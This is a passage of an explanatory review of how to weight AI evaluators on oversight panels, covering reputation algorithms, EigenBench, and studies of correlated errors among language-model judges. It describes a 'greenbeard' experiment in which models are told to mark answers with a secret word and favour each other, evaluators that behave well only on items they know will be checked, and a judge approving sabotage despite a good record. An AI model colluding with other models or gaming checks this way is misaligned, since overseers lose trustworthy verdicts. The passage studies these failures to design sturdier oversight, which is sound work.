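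Gentle penalties, however, are slow to lower the weight of an evaluator that has become worse after a long good record. This could easily happen on an AI panel when a vendor updates a model but keeps its name. As a remedy, Neuteboom describes running copies of the weighting algorithm with different starting dates and weighting each copy by its own recent success. The copies that start later leave out the old record. Choosing the starting dates carefully reduces the number of copies running at round 10,000 from 10,000 to 14.

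### The Influence Limiter: spending only what one has earned

Hedge gives every newcomer some weight immediately, so an attacker with many identities starts with most of the influence. Paul Resnick and Rahul Sami's 2007 Influence Limiter gives raters little influence until they earn more. *Manipulation-Resistant Recommender Systems through Influence Limits* explains the design for recommendations to a single user. The operator chooses n, the number of fake identities to withstand, and c, the total damage to tolerate.

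1. Each rater starts with a reputation of c/n.
2. Ratings of an item arrive one after another, and each would change the system's prediction of whether the user will like it. The system shrinks the change so that it cannot increase the prediction's error by more than the rater's current reputation.
3. If the user later rates the item, the system compares the error just before each rater's change with the error just after it. A rater that reduced the error gains that amount of reputation, and a rater that increased it loses that amount.

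If c = 1 and n = 100, a newcomer starts with a reputation of 0.01. Suppose error is the squared distance from the truth, the current prediction is a 50% chance that the user will like the item, and the newcomer's rating would raise it to 90% at full weight. Moving the prediction 1% of the way, to 50.4%, is enough to respect the limit. If the user likes the item, the squared error falls from 0.250 to 0.246 and the newcomer's reputation rises to 0.014. If the user dislikes it, the error rises to 0.254 and the reputation drops to 0.006.

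Reputation can never fall below zero, so one identity can do at most c/n more damage than good, and n fake identities can do at most c more in total, however they time their ratings. With c = 1, a hundred fakes can together do no more net damage than turning one perfect prediction into a completely wrong one. The proof holds regardless of how many raters are honest. Raters also gain the most influence by rating honestly.

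This protection means that the system at first ignores most of what honest newcomers know. In the example, a rater needs 15 equally helpful ratings in a row to reach full influence. To withstand 10,000 fakes instead of 100, the system would have to start each rater at a reputation of 0.0001, and a rater would need 29 such ratings. In general, Resnick and Sami proved that the information lost from each honest rater, summed over all the items it rates, grows no faster than log(n/c).

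In 2008 they proved that any system with the same robustness must, in the worst case, discard an amount of information from each honest rater that also grows with log(n/c). Their proof uses fake raters that guess at random. A lucky guesser looks like an informed rater until it has rated many items, so a system that limits lucky guessers must also limit informed raters. A system with a fixed damage limit therefore cannot be useful against unlimited fake raters, since it would have to ignore everybody.

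The Influence Limiter measures only the immediate effect of each rating. Resnick and Sami warn that an attacker could use one rating to distort how the system interprets later ones, and the system might attribute the resulting error to the later raters. They consider this a greater threat to recommender systems than to prediction markets, because recommender systems usually use well-known algorithms whose reactions an attacker can predict. They left a defence to future work.

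### DSybil: no reward for unnecessary help

Attackers can also exploit a system that measures how much raters help by the order of their ratings. An attacker who knows that a story will be popular can have fake identities vote first and collect credit for a recommendation that honest voters would have produced anyway. In *DSybil*, Yu, Shi and colleagues raise this objection to earlier schemes that rewarded early voters, and they design their own scheme to withhold credit for unnecessary votes.

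DSybil suits sites such as Digg, where readers voted for news stories they liked. It keeps a separate set of trust scores for each reader, and counts only votes in favour of a story. With the settings that Yu and colleagues recommend, the rules are:

1. Every voter starts with zero trust.
2. If a story's voters have at least one unit of trust between them, recommend that story. If no story has this much support, recommend one at random.
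3. If the reader likes a story that lacked this support, share half a unit of trust equally among those of its voters that have none, and then double the trust of all its voters.
4. If the reader likes a story that already had enough support, change nothing.
5. If the reader dislikes the story, halve the trust of everyone who voted for it.

Rule 4 prevents fakes from gaining trust by joining the winning side. Without it, each fake could vote for good stories until it had a full unit of trust and then push one bad story, so the damage would grow in proportion to the number of fakes. Attackers can exploit the rule by voting for good stories in large numbers so that honest voters gain no trust, but the reader gets good recommendations while they do so.

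Yu and colleagues also considered a trial period, in which a newcomer's votes would count only after it had cast, say, ten correct ones. They rejected the idea because a fake voter could cast ten correct votes and cheat on the eleventh, and the first ten would not have helped the reader.

The guarantee depends on the honest voters whose taste matches the reader's, whom Yu and colleagues call guides. The dimension D is the smallest number of guides whose votes together cover a substantial share of the good stories, such as 60%. If a reasonable fraction of the available stories are good, the expected number of bad recommendations grows no faster than D log M, where M is the largest number of fake votes on any one story. Yu and colleagues also proved that no algorithm can improve on this bound by more than a constant factor.

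DSybil allows an unlimited number of fake identities over time, because a new identity starts with no trust and each good story creates only a limited amount of new trust. This is compatible with Resnick and Sami's impossibility result because DSybil doesn't promise a fixed limit on damage, and its losses still rise with the number of fakes that vote on a story.

To see how large D is in practice, Yu and colleagues collected a year of Digg votes, about 45 million from 497,000 users on 36,000 stories. Even if only 1% of users shared the reader's taste, fewer than five guides covered 60% of the stories. So few were enough because a few people voted on a very large number of stories. If everyone had voted equally often, the same coverage would have required at least 240 guides.

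They then calculated the worst case for a reader who chooses 20 stories a day, half of them good and half bad before any filtering. With ten billion fake votes on each story and an average of 1,239 honest ones, at most about 12% of recommendations would be bad. If the attack began after the reader had used DSybil for a day, the figure would be 6%, or 4% after a month. Without an attack, it was 1.3%.

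The attack figures are upper limits from the theorem, which makes them more reassuring than results against a few chosen attacks. But they depend on some artificial inputs. The Digg data contained no negative votes, so Yu and colleagues added the bad stories themselves, and they picked the guides at random because they could not observe anyone's taste.

Yu and colleagues also found that the number of votes each honest person casts matters far more than the number of honest people. If every guide votes on twice as many stories, D and the losses roughly halve. Doubling the number of guides by adding exact copies barely reduces the losses. For an AI panel, this result favours a few evaluators that stay for years and judge a wide range of work over many short-lived ones.

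### Getting outcomes for AI evaluators

A Digg reader knows within minutes whether a story was worth reading. The operator of an AI panel may have to pay an expert to find out whether a verdict was right, and can afford to do so only occasionally. Hedge can still work with occasional checks if the operator picks the items at random and the evaluators cannot tell which ones will be checked. Checking 5% of verdicts multiplies the regret bound by √20, which raises it from 107 to 480 for ten evaluators and 10,000 rounds. If evaluators can recognise the checked items, the guarantee covers only those items, and an evaluator can behave well on them and badly on the rest.

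When nobody sets out to check outcomes, they often become known for only some decisions. If a panel approves a bad change to a program, the change may crash and expose the mistake. If it rejects a good change, nobody runs it, so an evaluator that rejects too much never loses weight for it. DSybil tolerates missing outcomes because the reader wants only some good stories and loses little if the system skips others. A panel that must judge every action cannot skip cases this way. DSybil also learns by recommending random stories when it has no trusted raters. The equivalent for a safety panel would be to let unvetted actions go ahead, which might be acceptable in an isolated test environment but hardly anywhere else.

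The outcomes must also be correct. Suppose the answer key comes from a model that is wrong 5% of the time, and one evaluator makes exactly the same mistakes. Over 10,000 questions, that evaluator gets a perfect score, and an evaluator that is always right appears to make 500 mistakes. With ten evaluators on the panel, Hedge would give the one that is always right less than a billionth of the other's weight. The regret bound would still hold, but it would limit disagreements with the faulty key rather than actual mistakes.

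### Low total loss and a single severe failure

Even when the correct outcome is known for every item, an evaluator with a good total score can have made a terrible mistake. Suppose that 20 of 10,000 actions are attempts at sabotage. One evaluator approves all 20 and is right about everything else, while another catches all 20 but makes 100 trivial mistakes. If every mistake counts the same, Hedge ends up giving the first evaluator about 31 times the weight of the second.

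The operator could make severe mistakes count for more. Losses must stay between 0 and 1, so if approving sabotage is a loss of 1, a trivial mistake might be a loss of 0.001. The regret bound for ten evaluators is still 107, but it now allows for 107 approvals of sabotage when only 20 attempts exist, so the guarantee no longer protects against anything. The second evaluator does still end with a little over twice the first one's weight.

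No choice of losses protects against an evaluator that behaves perfectly until the one occasion that matters. The Influence Limiter would let it decide that item, because its reputation would be high enough to cover the damage. Resnick and Sami chose this deliberately. They argue that a fixed limit on each participant's effect on every outcome, as in a voting scheme by Liad Wagman and Vincent Conitzer, wastes more information from good raters.

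The Influence Limiter's design makes sense for a news site. But when an action could cause irreversible harm, an operator has good reason to accept the waste and require approval from several evaluators, however good any one evaluator's record is. The requirement helps only if those evaluators are unlikely to fail together.

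## EigenBench: language models that judge each other's values

Some questions, such as whether a chatbot's reply was kind, can never be settled by a later test in the way a biopsy can settle whether a scan contained a tumour. *EigenBench* (Chang, Piff and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to rank models on such questions without correct answers. The operator writes down a set of values, called a constitution, and a population of language models judges one another's answers against it. EigenTrust then combines the verdicts, so the models judged to fit the constitution best have the most influence over which models are judged to fit it best. The final version appeared in 2026 at ICLR, a machine-learning conference.

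### From scenarios to ratings

The data come from many small comparisons:

1. Two models answer the same scenario, often a question from the Reddit forum AskReddit, such as "What's the purpose of life?" Neither model sees the constitution or knows that its answer will be judged.
2. A randomly chosen evaluator receives the constitution and both answers, without the names of the models that wrote them. It comments on each answer separately, then picks the better one or declares a tie. One criterion for "universal kindness" is to prefer actual caring to "performative concern".
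3. The evaluator compares the answers again in the opposite order. If its choice contradicts the first one, both count as ties.

The separate comments make evaluators more consistent. They reduced how often GPT-4.1 Nano chose whichever answer came first from 42% of cases to 24%. About a fifth of the data remained inconsistent, so the third step still matters.

A statistical model then turns these choices into two lists of numbers, or vectors, for each language model. The disposition v_j describes the answers that model j writes, and the judge lens u_i describes what model i rewards when it evaluates. Together they give the strength of j's answers in i's eyes:

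s_ij = exp(u_i · v_j).

Ignoring ties, evaluator i prefers j to k with probability s_ij / (s_ij + s_ik). The full version adds a number for how readily each evaluator declares a tie. Each evaluator has its own lens, so one may judge kindness by warmth and another by tact. The fitting procedure finds the vectors that best fit the recorded choices, without labeling the qualities they represent.

The next step is the trust matrix. Again ignoring ties, its entries are

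T_ij = s_ij / Σ_l s_il,

the probability that evaluator i would pick j's answer as the best in the whole population. EigenTrust then finds the scores t that satisfy t = tT, starting from equal weights and using no trusted seed. Chang and colleagues picture a rotating chair, in which each evaluator names as its successor the model that answered best. A model's score is the share of time it spends in the chair. With N models, the published rating is

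1500 + 400 log₁₀(N t_j),

which resembles the Elo ratings of chess players. A model with an average score gets 1500, and every 120 points above that doubles its weight.

Suppose three models give answers that vary in two qualities. A has the disposition (1.10, 0), B has (0, 0.69) and C has (0, 0). As evaluators, A rewards only the first quality, with a lens of (1, 0), B rewards only the second, with (0, 1), and C rewards both, with (1, 1). Since exp(1.10) is about 3, exp(0.69) is about 2 and exp(0) is 1, C rates the strengths of A, B and C at about 3, 2 and 1, and gives A half of its trust.

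| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust given by A | 60% | 20% | 20% |
| Trust given by B | 25% | 50% | 25% |
| Trust given by C | 50% | 33% | 17% |
| Final score | 46.5% | 32.6% | 20.9% |
| Rating | 1558 | 1496 | 1419 |

With equal weights, the scores would have been 45.0%, 34.4% and 20.6%. The order is the same, and A gains a little because it rates itself highly.

### Whether a kind model is a good judge of kindness

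Weighting evaluators by their own scores makes sense only if models that fit the constitution better are also better at recognising which models fit it. Chang and colleagues state this as the premise behind their choice of EigenTrust. The original EigenTrust rests on a parallel assumption that peers with good files give honest ratings.

*Notes on EigenBench*, a reader's post on the forum LessWrong, points out that having a trait is different from being able to recognise it. A sophisticated model could spot excessive compliance without being compliant itself. An excessively compliant evaluator might give compliance high marks because it assumes the person asking wants them. The post calls this "complete speculation", but the distinction is sound, and the results of Nordfors's Metanym Game give some reason to take it seriously.

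The premise looks weakest when the constitution describes something bad. *Side Effects of Character Training*, a follow-up presented in 2026, used EigenBench on versions of a small Qwen model trained to have traits such as being loving, sarcastic or misaligned. On the misalignment constitution, the sarcastic version scored 140 points above the untrained model and the misaligned version 115 points above it. Each therefore had about twice the untrained model's weight in deciding which answers were misaligned. The follow-up concedes that a misaligned model may be a poor judge of anything because it may ignore its instructions, and suggests an unweighted average for such constitutions.

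On ordinary constitutions, weighting the judges may matter less than its prominence suggests. In a ranking of eight models for kindness, Gemini 2.5 Pro came first with a rating of 1551 and Llama 4 Maverick last with 1435. The formula implies that Gemini's verdicts carried only about twice the weight of Llama's, so a plain average would probably have produced a similar ranking.

In the one test against correct answers, Chang and colleagues ran 15 models on GPQA's 448 science questions and withheld the answer key from the evaluators. The resulting ranking put 12 of the 105 pairs of models in the wrong order. A result at least this accurate would happen by chance about once in a million tries, so the test is good evidence that models can rank one another on science questions. It is weak evidence that weighting them helped, because the highest-scoring evaluator had only 1.6 times the weight of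 the lowest. It also can't show that kinder models are better judges of kindness, because answering a physics question correctly and recognising a correct answer draw on much the same knowledge.

### Tests against people, prompts and new models

Chang and colleagues also compared the models' judgments with those of seven people, including some of the researchers, who each made about 400 comparisons on the kindness criteria. They estimated from these how much each person trusted each of the eight models, then measured how far any two evaluators differed, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 2 (no overlap). The average distance was 0.3133 between two people and 0.3130 between a person and a model.

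The first figure is too low because the average includes each person's distance from themselves, which is always zero. Without those seven zeros it is 0.366, so the models were closer to the people than the people were to one another. Part of that gap is probably noise, since 400 comparisons give only a rough estimate of a person's taste. The human lenses also varied widely, and a model with taste near the middle of such a group can be fairly close to everyone in it. Seven people, some of them the method's inventors, are too few to show that models judge kindness as the public would.

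The scores respond to behaviour, not just to a model's reputation or its opinion of itself. When the researchers gave five models five different personas, such as "utilitarian" or "corporate", the persona accounted for 79% of the variation in scores and the underlying model for 21%. The 79% includes variation that arose because a persona affected some models more than others. When eight models rated their own kindness from 1 to 7, Grok 4 gave itself a perfect score and Claude 4 Sonnet gave itself the lowest. EigenBench ranked Claude third and Grok sixth.

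Rewording the constitution made little difference to the ratings. *Notes on EigenBench* reports a largest standard deviation of 16 points across wordings. Changing the scenarios mattered more, so a model's kindness rating depends on the kind of conversation used to test it. Gemini 2.5 Pro came first among five models on all three sets of scenarios, but Grok 4 rose from 1468 on AskReddit questions to 1559 on prompts that volunteers had written for a chatbot, while Claude 4 Sonnet fell from 1530 to 1460.

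To test whether scores depend on which models take part, Chang and colleagues started with four models from four developers and added two Claude models, separately and together, rescaling the scores to keep the original four comparable. Most of the original models' scores moved by ten points or less, but Grok 4's fell from 1501 to 1478 when both Claude models were added. Claude 4 Sonnet scored 1530 without Claude 3.5 Haiku in the population and 1543 with it. Family favouritism could explain the rise, but Haiku's score fell from 1427 to 1420 when Sonnet was added, so any favouritism wasn't mutual. Two models from one family are too few to distinguish favouritism from other differences in how models judge.

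### Near-copies of one model

The effect of model families is easier to see in the algorithm itself than in this experiment. Suppose the developer of A in the three-model example enters an exact copy. Every evaluator now divides its trust among four models, two of which give the same answers and evaluate in the same way. Together, A and its copy receive 67% of the weight, up from A's 46.5%. Most of the increase comes from having two entries, since the pair would have received 64% even if all evaluators had been weighted equally.

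The change would be hard to see in the published ratings. A's rating falls from 1558 to 1551, because the formula compares each model with an average that now includes the copy. But A's lead over B grows from 62 points to 98, and B's lead over C shrinks from 77 to 57 because A rates B and C equally. As more copies were added, the whole ranking would converge on A's own judgments.

A developer can gain influence without cheating, because its influence depends partly on how many models it has released. The largest run of EigenBench, which covered 37 models and 140,000 comparisons, included six models from OpenAI and one each from Microsoft and Baidu. In *Side Effects of Character Training*, 12 of the 15 models in the main experiment were versions of the same Qwen model. The paper suggests a plain average, which would still give that family 80% of the votes.

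The judge lenses that EigenBench produces could help an operator find duplicate evaluators. Evaluators with nearly identical lenses could share one vote, as the four clones did in the seven-evaluator example. The operator would still have to decide whether two evaluators with similar lenses have a common origin or are independent models that happen to agree about kindness.

### Votes for oneself and secret signals

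EigenBench counts models' judgments of their own answers. The published procedure draws the evaluator from the entire population, including the two models whose answers it compares, although one diagram of the method describes the evaluator as a third model. With five models, an evaluator would be judging its own answer in 40% of comparisons, and with eight in 25%. Hiding the models' names helps prevent favouritism only if a model can't recognise its own style.

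*LLMs Judge Themselves* (2025) also has each model rank a shuffled, anonymous set of answers that includes its own, while *Multi-LLM Collaborative Alignment via Stackelberg Games* bars both competitors from scoring their own contest. Excluding self-judgments from EigenBench would take more than deleting each model's trust in itself. In the three-model example, deleting those entries and rescaling the rest puts C ahead of B, although no evaluator prefers C to B. This happens because each evaluator is left with a different set of candidates, so the evaluators' shares are no longer comparable.

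Chang and colleagues also tested deliberate favouritism, modelled on the greenbeard effect in biology, in which organisms recognise others that carry the same gene by a visible sign and help them. They instructed copies of GPT-4.1 Mini to put the word "plebeian" in every answer and to prefer any answer that contained it, then added up to five of these greenbeards to three honest personas. The greenbeards' ratings rose rapidly as their number grew, while the honest personas' ratings barely changed, even when the greenbeards outnumbered them.

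That stability mainly shows that the honest personas kept their positions relative to one another, not that they kept their influence, because the graph pins their scores to their group average. The greenbeards also sometimes disobeyed their prompt and chose an honest answer. The researchers expect that, with a more forceful prompt, the greenbeards would dominate the ranking once they were a majority.

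A single dishonest evaluator can gain most of the weight, because self-judgments count and no seed returns trust to the honest models. For example, among four models that write equally good answers, three might be honest and give each model 25% of their trust, while one greenbeard picks its own answer over any rival's 98% of the time. The greenbeard then keeps 94% of its trust for itself and ends up with 81% of the total weight. If the operator barred self-judgments, the attacker would need an accomplice.

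The paper does contain a version with something like a seed. In each round, a chosen fraction of the trust goes to the verdicts of particular people, whose opinions the models can't change. In a demonstration with six models and two people, the scores moved towards each person's verdicts as that person's fraction grew. The researchers present this as a way to combine human and machine judgments, but it would also limit what a greenbeard could gain.

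### A shared outlook that certifies itself

EigenBench does without correct labels partly because people disagree about values. Chang and colleagues note that one person's "kind" may be another's "fawning". An answer key for kindness would have to take one side, so scores based on it would measure agreement with whoever wrote it. EigenBench asks many evaluators and lets each apply its own interpretation, which keeps the disagreement in the data. The approach is also practical, because human judgments are expensive and a developer may want to check a model against a new constitution every week.

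The idea came from *Eigenmorality*, a blog post by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson that also contains the best-known objection to it. Aaronson defined a moral person as someone who cooperates with moral people, and used the same mathematics to resolve the circularity. He then imagined a society in which 98% of people are always kind to one another and always cruel to the other 2%, who are kind only among themselves. The calculation scores the 98% as almost perfectly good and their victims as almost perfectly evil.

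In EigenBench, the majority would be a set of models with a common outlook, perhaps because their developers trained them on similar data and to behave in similar ways. If most of them rate fawning as kindness, the models that fawn score well and gain weight, while an evaluator that rates fawning poorly loses weight. *Who can we trust?* (2026), which also estimates the reliability of language-model evaluators without labels, warns that better agreement does not mean shared biases are gone.

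ValueArena (2026), a public leaderboard built on EigenBench, changes the weighting but still has this problem. It can draw its evaluators from a separate pool, and in each round it redistributes part of the trust equally among all evaluators. But an evaluator gains trust by agreeing with the ranking that the pool's own verdicts produced. According to ValueArena's description of the method, systematic agreement across the pool "still shows up as 'truth'".

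Aaronson also discusses a philosophical version of the objection from a novel-like book by Rebecca Goldstein, in which Plato visits Google. Her Plato argues that choosing a ranking formula is already a moral choice, so no formula can be the foundation of morality. Aaronson agrees, but replies that Google's ranking of web pages is useful even though its engineers needed some prior notion of importance to design it.

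His reply works for web search because users notice bad results and go elsewhere. An EigenBench score has no such check unless people supply one, so it is best read as an opinion poll of a particular set of models about how well a model fits the constitution. A developer can use the poll to find out whether a new model is more sarcastic than the last one, but would need a reason to trust the models that answered before treating the score as evidence that a model's values are good.

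## How many independent votes an AI judge panel contains

EigenBench has no answer key, so it cannot separate a shared outlook from a correct one. With an answer key, researchers can measure how much a panel's members duplicate one another by checking how often they are wrong on the same items. They usually report this as the number of effective votes, meaning how many independent evaluators the panel is equivalent to. Recent estimates for panels of well-known language models are about two or three, and adding more models barely raises that number.

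### Nine evaluators worth about two votes

Guneet Kohli of Apple measured this for nine models from seven families in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (May 2026). The models, which included GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, answered 1,000 questions from each of three language-inference datasets. In MNLI and SNLI, the model decides whether one statement follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In AlphaNLI, it picks the better of two hypotheses. Each question had labels from 100 people, and Kohli treated the most common label as correct.

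For every pair of evaluators, Kohli calculated the correlation between their errors, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if both evaluators are wrong on exactly the same items. On MNLI the average over the 36 pairs was 0.391. A formula from the survey statistician Leslie Kish turns this into effective votes. For k evaluators with an average error correlation of r,

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) r) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18.

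If k evaluators make independent errors, averaging their verdicts divides the variance of the error by k. Averaging only partly cancels correlated errors, so the variance falls only as much as it would with a smaller number of independent evaluators. As k grows, that number approaches 1/r, which is 2.6 here. The first five evaluators supply 1.96 independent votes, and a hundred more like the original nine would add less than half a vote.

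Kohli also simulated how accurate a panel of nine evaluators would be if they had the same individual error patterns but made their mistakes independently. The last row below comes from RewardBench, a test in which evaluators choose the better of two chatbot answers.

| Questions | Effective votes | Panel's accuracy | Best single evaluator | Simulated independent panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
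| SNLI | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

The comparison with the best evaluator slightly understates the panel's value, because an operator needs an answer key to identify that evaluator. Claude Sonnet 4.5 came first on SNLI and RewardBench but was right on only 68.3% of MNLI, so an operator who had picked it for its SNLI score would have done better on MNLI with the panel. The panel also beat its average member on MNLI by 4.5 percentage points.

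All nine evaluators gave the same answer on 319 of the MNLI questions, and they were right on 90.9% of these. They were all wrong on the other 29, whereas independent evaluators would have made almost no unanimous mistakes. Unanimous answers were still more reliable than the rest, since the panel was right on only 63.1% of the other questions. But an operator who skips human review whenever the panel is unanimous can expect about one in eleven of those answers to be wrong on questions like these.

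Choosing models from different developers did little to make the votes more independent. Pairs from the same developer were only slightly more correlated than other pairs (by 0.047), and the most correlated pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 0.603. A panel with one model from each family had 1.93 effective votes. Rewording the prompt, reversing the order of the labels or adding some randomness to the answers left the number of effective votes between 2.15 and 2.18. Asking the evaluators to reason step by step made the panel worse, with 1.94 effective votes and 69.2% accuracy.

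Kish's formula works best when all pairs of evaluators are about equally correlated. In the earlier example of three good evaluators and four clones, it gives 2.6 effective votes, even though the clones decide every verdict. A second method, which divides k by the largest eigenvalue of the correlation table, gives 1.75 for that panel. On Kohli's panel the two methods agree (2.18 and 2.16), which suggests that it contains no such group of clones. An operator with an answer key can easily check for clones by running both methods.

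### What "wrong" means when people disagree

People often disagree about these questions. At least 80% of the 100 people chose the same label on only 179 of the 1,000 MNLI items. If the evaluators all choose the same label as a large minority of people, they are all marked wrong together, which can by itself make their errors look correlated. Suppose several evaluators are each right on 90% of yes-or-no questions and make independent mistakes, but the answer key is wrong on 10% of the items. Each evaluator then appears to be wrong 18% of the time, and the correlation between their apparent errors is 0.39, the same as Kohli's figure for MNLI.

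Some of the measured correlation probably comes from disputed labels. On the 179 clearer items, the panel had 2.67 effective votes, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.30 instead of 0.39. Of the 51 items that all nine evaluators got "wrong", 22 had no label that half the people supported, and on average 35% of people had given the panel's answer.

But disputed labels can't explain most of the correlation. A faulty answer key would raise the correlation of every pair by a similar amount, and the least correlated pair, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 Scout, had a correlation of only 0.161. Even if every pair's correlation were that low, nine evaluators would amount to 3.9 effective votes. The panel did no better on RewardBench, which has fixed answers instead of majority opinions, but this is weaker evidence than it seems because a few faulty answers can greatly raise the apparent correlation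 between accurate evaluators. A key that is wrong on 3% of items would give independent evaluators with 95% accuracy an apparent correlation of 0.33. The exact number of effective votes is therefore uncertain, but it is far below nine.

### Why weighting made so little difference

Kohli tried three ways of weighting the evaluators to close the gap between the actual panel and the simulated independent one. The best stable result came from Dawid and Skene's method, which does not use the correct answers. It closed 10.5% of the gap on AlphaNLI but lowered accuracy on MNLI. Weighting evaluators by their accuracy on checked questions closed less than 1% of the gap on MNLI and left accuracy unchanged, to one decimal place, on the other three datasets.

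Accuracy weights failed on MNLI because the evaluators' scores ranged only from 64.4% to 71.8%, so even ideal weights could do little to improve the result. With weights proportional to accuracy, the five worst evaluators together always outweigh the four best, so the weights can do little except break ties. The log-odds weights for yes-or-no questions would favor the best evaluators only slightly more, giving the four best and the five worst almost exactly the same total.

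The third method gave less weight to evaluators whose errors overlapped with others'. It closed 20.6% of the gap on RewardBench but reduced accuracy on AlphaNLI from 88.7% to 86.2%. Kohli attributes the instability to overfitting, meaning that the weights fit chance patterns in the data used to set them.

Kohli concludes that no weighting scheme can extract a third independent view from about 2.2 effective votes, but this goes further than the evidence. Kish's formula describes a plain average and does not limit how well other ways of combining votes can work. The panel with four clones has 2.6 effective votes by this formula, yet the right weights raise its accuracy from 60% to 89.6%.

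### Panels that gained from learned weights

Three other studies found larger gains. *Who can we trust?* had eight small open models compare pairs of texts, such as two summaries of a news article. Its method gives each text i a quality score s_i and each evaluator k a noise level σ_k. The probability that evaluator k prefers text i to text j is

1 / (1 + e^(−(s_i − s_j)/σ_k)).

The fitting procedure estimates both sets of numbers from the comparisons alone. A noisy evaluator gets a large σ_k, so its preferences have less effect on the scores. On summaries, the resulting rankings had an average correlation of 0.505 with human rankings, compared with 0.452 for a plain average of the evaluators' preferences. Most of that gain came from fitting a single consistent ranking, which reached 0.494 even when every evaluator had equal weight.

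The weighted panel only matched the best single evaluator, which scored 0.504, but the method did not require knowing in advance which evaluator was best. The evaluators also differed far more than Kohli's, and the weakest scored only 0.157. The estimated noise levels call for some caution because they track consistency more closely than accuracy. They correlate at 0.90 with how rarely an evaluator contradicts itself by preferring A to B, B to C and C to A, and at 0.72 with how well it matches people. A group of evaluators that always preferred the longer text would be perfectly consistent and agree with one another, so it would gain weight.

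*Who Judges the Judge?* uses human scores to train software that predicts how reliable each of ten models will be on a given text. The software learns when each model tends to score close to a human, using features such as the text's length, readability and topic. One task was to judge whether an answer stuck to its source documents. The study measured agreement with human rankings by Kendall's tau, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. The plain average scored 0.58, the best single evaluator 0.63, a fixed set of weights learned from human scores 0.65, and weights chosen separately for each text 0.68.

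This panel clearly beat its best member, but it relied on human scores to learn where each evaluator tends to fail. Gemini 2.0 Flash, for example, often gave full marks to long answers that the documents didn't support, and the software learned to leave it out on such texts. The learned patterns carried over only partly to new subject areas. When the panel went wrong, the predicted reliability of even its best members tended to be lower, which provides a warning that a vote count doesn't.

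*Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* accounts for correlated errors with an Ising model, which gives each evaluator a number for its own tendency to vote "yes" and each pair a number for its tendency to vote together. In the more flexible version, all these numbers can depend on whether the true answer is "yes" or "no". Software estimates them without labels, using Dawid and Skene's back-and-forth procedure.

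The researchers prove that the pattern of agreement among evaluators can reveal the answer. In their most extreme example, each evaluator says "yes" half the time whatever the truth, so a single vote carries no information. But the evaluators tend to agree with one another, on either verdict, when the true answer is "yes", and tend to split when it is "no". A rule based on how lopsided the vote is therefore becomes almost always right as the panel grows, while a rule that assumes independence gets no information from the same votes.

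They then tested ten models as evaluators on real tasks. When the task was to decide whether a passage answered a question, the flexible Ising model was right on 91.2% of items, a plain majority on 80.4% and weights that assume independence on 82.0%. For toxic comments, the figures were 79.2%, 69.5% and 69.4%. For judging whether summaries were factually accurate, they were 80.1%, 56.1% and 73.7%. About half of the summaries were accurate, so the plain majority did little better than chance. Most of the evaluators probably leaned towards the same answer, and some of the gain must have come from correcting that lean.

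| Study and task | Plain vote or average | Best weighted result | Best single evaluator | Uses human answers to set weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, MNLI | 72.0% | 72.4% | 71.8% | Yes |
| *Who can we trust?*, summaries | 0.452 | 0.505 | 0.504 | No |
| *Who Judges the Judge?*, support from documents | 0.58 | 0.68 | 0.63 | Yes |
| *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, relevance | 80.4% | 91.2% | Not in the comparison | No |

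The first three rows are compatible, because weighting should help more when evaluators differ a lot, as in the second row, or when human scores show where each one fails, as in the third. The fourth row conflicts with Kohli's claim that no weighting scheme can overcome correlation. It doesn't show whether modelling dependence beats using the best evaluator, which Kohli also tested weighting against. Applying the Ising model to Kohli's votes would be a direct test. Until then, an operator with a few hundred checked answers has good reason to compare any weighted panel with both a plain vote and the best single member.

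### More capable models make more similar mistakes

Replacing every member of a panel with a better model may not produce more effective votes. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, compared 130 models from a public leaderboard. Raw agreement would have been misleading, since two independent models that are each right 90% of the time are both right or both wrong on 82% of questions by chance. Their measure, CAPA, corrects for this:

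CAPA = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

The measure counts two wrong models as agreeing only to the extent that they favour the same wrong option, and it accounts for each model's confidence. A score of zero means that two models agree no more than independent models of the same accuracy would.

Goel and colleagues sorted the models into five bands by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in the same band. On both sets of test questions, mistakes were more alike in the more accurate bands. Harder questions seemed to explain little of this trend. The trend was stronger among models trained to follow instructions, the kind that operators use as evaluators.

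AI evaluators also favour models that make mistakes like their own. When nine models marked the answers of 39 others without an answer key, all nine showed this bias, even after the researchers allowed for accuracy. Qwen2.5-72B, for instance, judged a smaller Qwen model right 71% of the time and Llama-3.1-70B right 67% of the time, although the smaller Qwen had scored 41% and Llama 51% on multiple-choice versions of the questions. Barring evaluators from judging models from their own family would remove this error, but not the favouritism towards similar models from other developers.

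These are correlations across existing models, and Goel and colleagues note that proving a cause would require making a model less similar without making it less capable. A newer measurement also suggests that panels contain few independent votes. Acharya, Pan and Verkhovsky (2026), in *ROPOLL*, collected scores from 13 open models and found typical correlations of 0.3 to 0.7. By Kish's formula, a panel of any size has at most 3.3 effective votes at a correlation of 0.3, and at most 1.4 at 0.7. The researchers chose panels of three. Most of the evaluators in these studies date from 2025 or earlier, so the results do not show whether the newest models are even more alike.

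Acharya and colleagues mainly address a different problem, evaluators that break down. The smallest model in their pool failed to return a readable score on 33% of one dataset's multilingual items, and the software recorded these failures as zeros. A few such scores can pull an average far from the truth. They replace the average with the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the evaluators' scores, which stays close to the truth as long as most evaluators do. With three evaluators, it can withstand one failure. The method does not protect against a mistake that most of the panel shares. For example, if four of seven evaluators are clones, the geometric median is exactly the clones' score.

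### Copying and corroboration can look the same

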